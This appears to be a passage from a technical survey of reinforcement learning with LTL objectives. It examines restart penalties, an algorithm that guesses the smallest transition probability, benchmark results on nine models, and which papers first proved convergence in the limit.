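The convergence theorem holds "for a suitable value of c", and finding one again requires knowledge of the environment. A policy that restarts the automaton in a fraction f of all steps has an average reward of at most f · c + (1 − f). This is negative if c is below −1/f, so such a policy cannot be optimal. The proof therefore sets the threshold for c at −1/f, where f is the smallest restart fraction among the positional policies that keep restarting. If one of them restarts very rarely, c must be a very large negative number.

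A variant of the leaking loop shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the robot can climb out of the pit, and the specification is (F G a) or (G F b). The robot can guess "always a" and wait on the ledge, where it falls with probability 0.001 per step. After each fall it climbs back, restarts the automaton and makes the same guess. It can also walk back and forth between two other cells, one labelled b. Walking satisfies the specification with certainty and earns an average of 0.5 per step. Waiting fails with certainty but earns an average of about 1 + 0.001 · c, so the robot prefers walking only if c is below about −500. If it falls only once in a million steps, c must be below about −500,000.

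The method replaces a discount factor that must be close enough to one with a penalty that must be severe enough. If a leak is rare, the discount factor must be extremely close to one or the penalty extremely severe. The theorem also covers only positional policies. A policy with unlimited memory could restart the automaton less and less often, so that the penalties disappear from the average, and still fail the objective.

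Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on a set of communicating environments with absolute liveness specifications. They report that it reliably found optimal policies in a single uninterrupted run, where earlier methods failed because their products were not communicating. It needed about as much training as earlier methods that were allowed to reset. The first result is good evidence that the added action works as intended, but it is weak evidence against discounting, since the earlier methods were built for learning with resets.

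When the automaton enters a state from which it cannot reach an accepting transition, such as "dead", the designer can also speed up learning by sending it straight back to its initial state with the penalty c. This saves the time the agent would otherwise spend in such states and does not change which policies are optimal.

### Guessing the smallest transition probability

Palasamudram and colleagues use no rewards at all. A finite-sample guarantee is possible for a learner that knows a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, so their algorithm guesses one and halves the guess at every stage. Stage k sets three numbers to 1/2^k: the guessed minimum probability, the tolerance and the failure probability. It then proceeds as follows:

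1. It runs N_k simulations and counts how often each action leads to each next state. The simulations mostly follow the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but sometimes take random ones.
2. It computes a cautious estimate of each transition probability by subtracting an error margin from the observed frequency.
3. It merges the states of each end component into one.
4. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching the target from each state. The cautious estimates add up to less than one, and the missing probability counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound.
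5. It returns a deterministic policy that takes the actions with the highest upper bounds.

Without the merging in step 3, the upper bound in a loop could stay at one forever, like a wrong Q-value in the pit. But merging states is correct only if they have no undiscovered exit, and the algorithm relies on the guess to check this. If an exit had probability at least 1/2^k, n tries of the action would miss it with probability at most (1 − 1/2^k)^n. The algorithm treats a set of states as an end component once n is large enough to make this probability very small.

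In one of the mirror-image environments from the impossibility proof, the right action leads from the start to the goal with probability one in a million. At stage 10, the guess is 1/1,024. If the check for exits gets a third of the stage's failure probability, it needs about 16,000 tries of each action. The chance that none of these 32,000 tries leads out of the start is about 97 per cent. In that case, the algorithm treats the start as a state the agent can never leave and sets both bounds on the probability of reaching the goal to zero, although the correct value is one. At stage 20, the guess falls below one in a million for the first time, and the check needs about 31 million tries of each action, which makes missing the exit practically impossible.

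### Why the learner cannot tell when it has finished

The proof that the policies become optimal has three steps. Once 1/2^k is no larger than the smallest transition probability, the finite-sample result applies, and a large enough N_k gives a policy within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. Once 1/2^k is also smaller than the satisfaction gap, no deterministic positional policy lies between the optimum and the tolerance, so the policy must be exactly optimal. Let K be the first stage at which both conditions hold. The probability that any stage from K onwards returns a policy that is not optimal is at most

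1/2^K + 1/2^(K+1) + 1/2^(K+2) + … = 2/2^K.

The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. In the mirror-image example, K is 20, and the chance of any later mistake is at most about two in a million.

A user who knew K could therefore stop there with a finite-sample guarantee. But K depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap, which are both unknown to the learner. The user cannot infer K from the bounds either. At stage 10 of the example, the lower and upper bounds are equal because the algorithm has wrongly ruled out an exit. The same data would also fit an environment where the goal is unreachable.

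The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest transition probability, but the stages themselves become enormous. In the proof, N_k has to be large enough for the least likely transition to appear many times. If the simulations take a random action with probability μ, the guaranteed chance of seeing that transition in one simulation is only

(μ / (2^k · |A|))^|S|.

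With three states, two actions and μ = 0.1, this is about one in 8.6 trillion at stage 10. The researchers call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large" and do not use it in their experiments.

The algorithm is model-based and assumes that the user specifies the target states. The researchers describe a model-free version as future work. Extending an asymptotic guarantee from reachability to all of LTL takes an extra step, although Palasamudram and colleagues argue that any algorithm with the first guarantee immediately gives the second. The targets would be the accepting end components of the product, and the learner can't identify these without knowing which transitions are possible. The sink scheme turns an LTL objective into reachability without that knowledge, but it needs a high enough ζ. The algorithm could probably recompute the targets from its estimated model at every stage, because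 the estimated graph is eventually correct, but the paper doesn't work this out.

### Nine benchmarks

The researchers ran a modified version of the algorithm ten times on each of nine standard models. The table gives the highest possible probability of reaching the target, the probability under the learned policy, and the stage and number of samples at which the policy's performance stopped changing.

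| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Philosophers MDP 3 | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Firewire Abst | 623 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
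| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |

The median stage is 2, but the stage number is a poor measure of experience, because the six models that settled at stage 2 did so after anywhere from 35,000 to 569 million samples. Most of the models are also easy in one respect. In six of the nine, the target can be reached with certainty, and in Zeroconf the best probability is zero to two decimal places, so no policy can do noticeably worse than another. On Rabin 3, the policy was already perfect when the algorithm had seen only 3.9 per cent of the states. Only CSMA and Pacman have a best probability clearly between zero and one. Their learned policies measured 0.01 below it, which may be sampling error, so it is unclear whether those policies are exactly optimal.

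The bounds took much longer to settle than the policies. On the dining philosophers model, the policy settled at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. A user who did not know the benchmark's correct probability and waited for the bounds to narrow would have run about fourteen more stages.

The guarantee does not cover the version used in the experiments. In that version, the number of simulations grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered, far more slowly than the proof requires. It also ends a simulation when no new state has appeared for |S|² steps, and it stops the whole run when the gap between the bounds changes by no more than a chosen threshold. In the mirror-image example, such a stopping rule could end training long before stage 20. The experiments still show that good policies can appear early on models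 of this size, which the theory neither predicts nor rules out.

### Who had an asymptotic guarantee first

Palasamudram and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the 2024 paper *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* is the only earlier work with asymptotic convergence for LTL. Bozkurt and colleagues had already claimed guaranteed convergence for their two-discount scheme in 2019, but the two claims are compatible. Bozkurt and colleagues show that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy when the discount factor is above a threshold that depends on the environment. The 2024 paper shows that a single algorithm converges to an optimal policy in every environment, with no parameter chosen for the environment.

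Only the second statement meets Alur and colleagues' definition of convergence in the limit. They had listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could achieve this for LTL. The two-discount scheme cannot do so with a fixed discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* raises this objection to the earlier discounted methods in general. The 2022 result of Kazemi and colleagues also falls short of the definition, since it needs a suitable penalty and covers only some environments and specifications.

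The two statements differ little, though, because the rising schedule would also work for the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, which lacked a rule for raising the discount factor. At stage k, one could set 1 − γ_B to 1/k and 1 − γ to 1/k², and call an algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee for the surrogate reward, with tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The surrogate values of the finitely many deterministic positional policies converge to their satisfaction probabilities, so from some stage on every successful call returns an optimal policy. This approach needs neither average rewards nor a reward machine with a list of transitions.

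The 2024 theorem states that the values of the policies converge to the optimum and that every policy is exactly optimal from some iteration on, which holds once the policies are deterministic. Palasamudram and colleagues mention only the convergence of values when they describe their own guarantee as stronger. Both results are stronger than regret-free guarantees, which allow infinitely many non-optimal policies. The 2026 paper improves on the earlier work by expressing the decisive stage in terms of the smallest transition probability and the satisfaction gap, and by providing an implementation.
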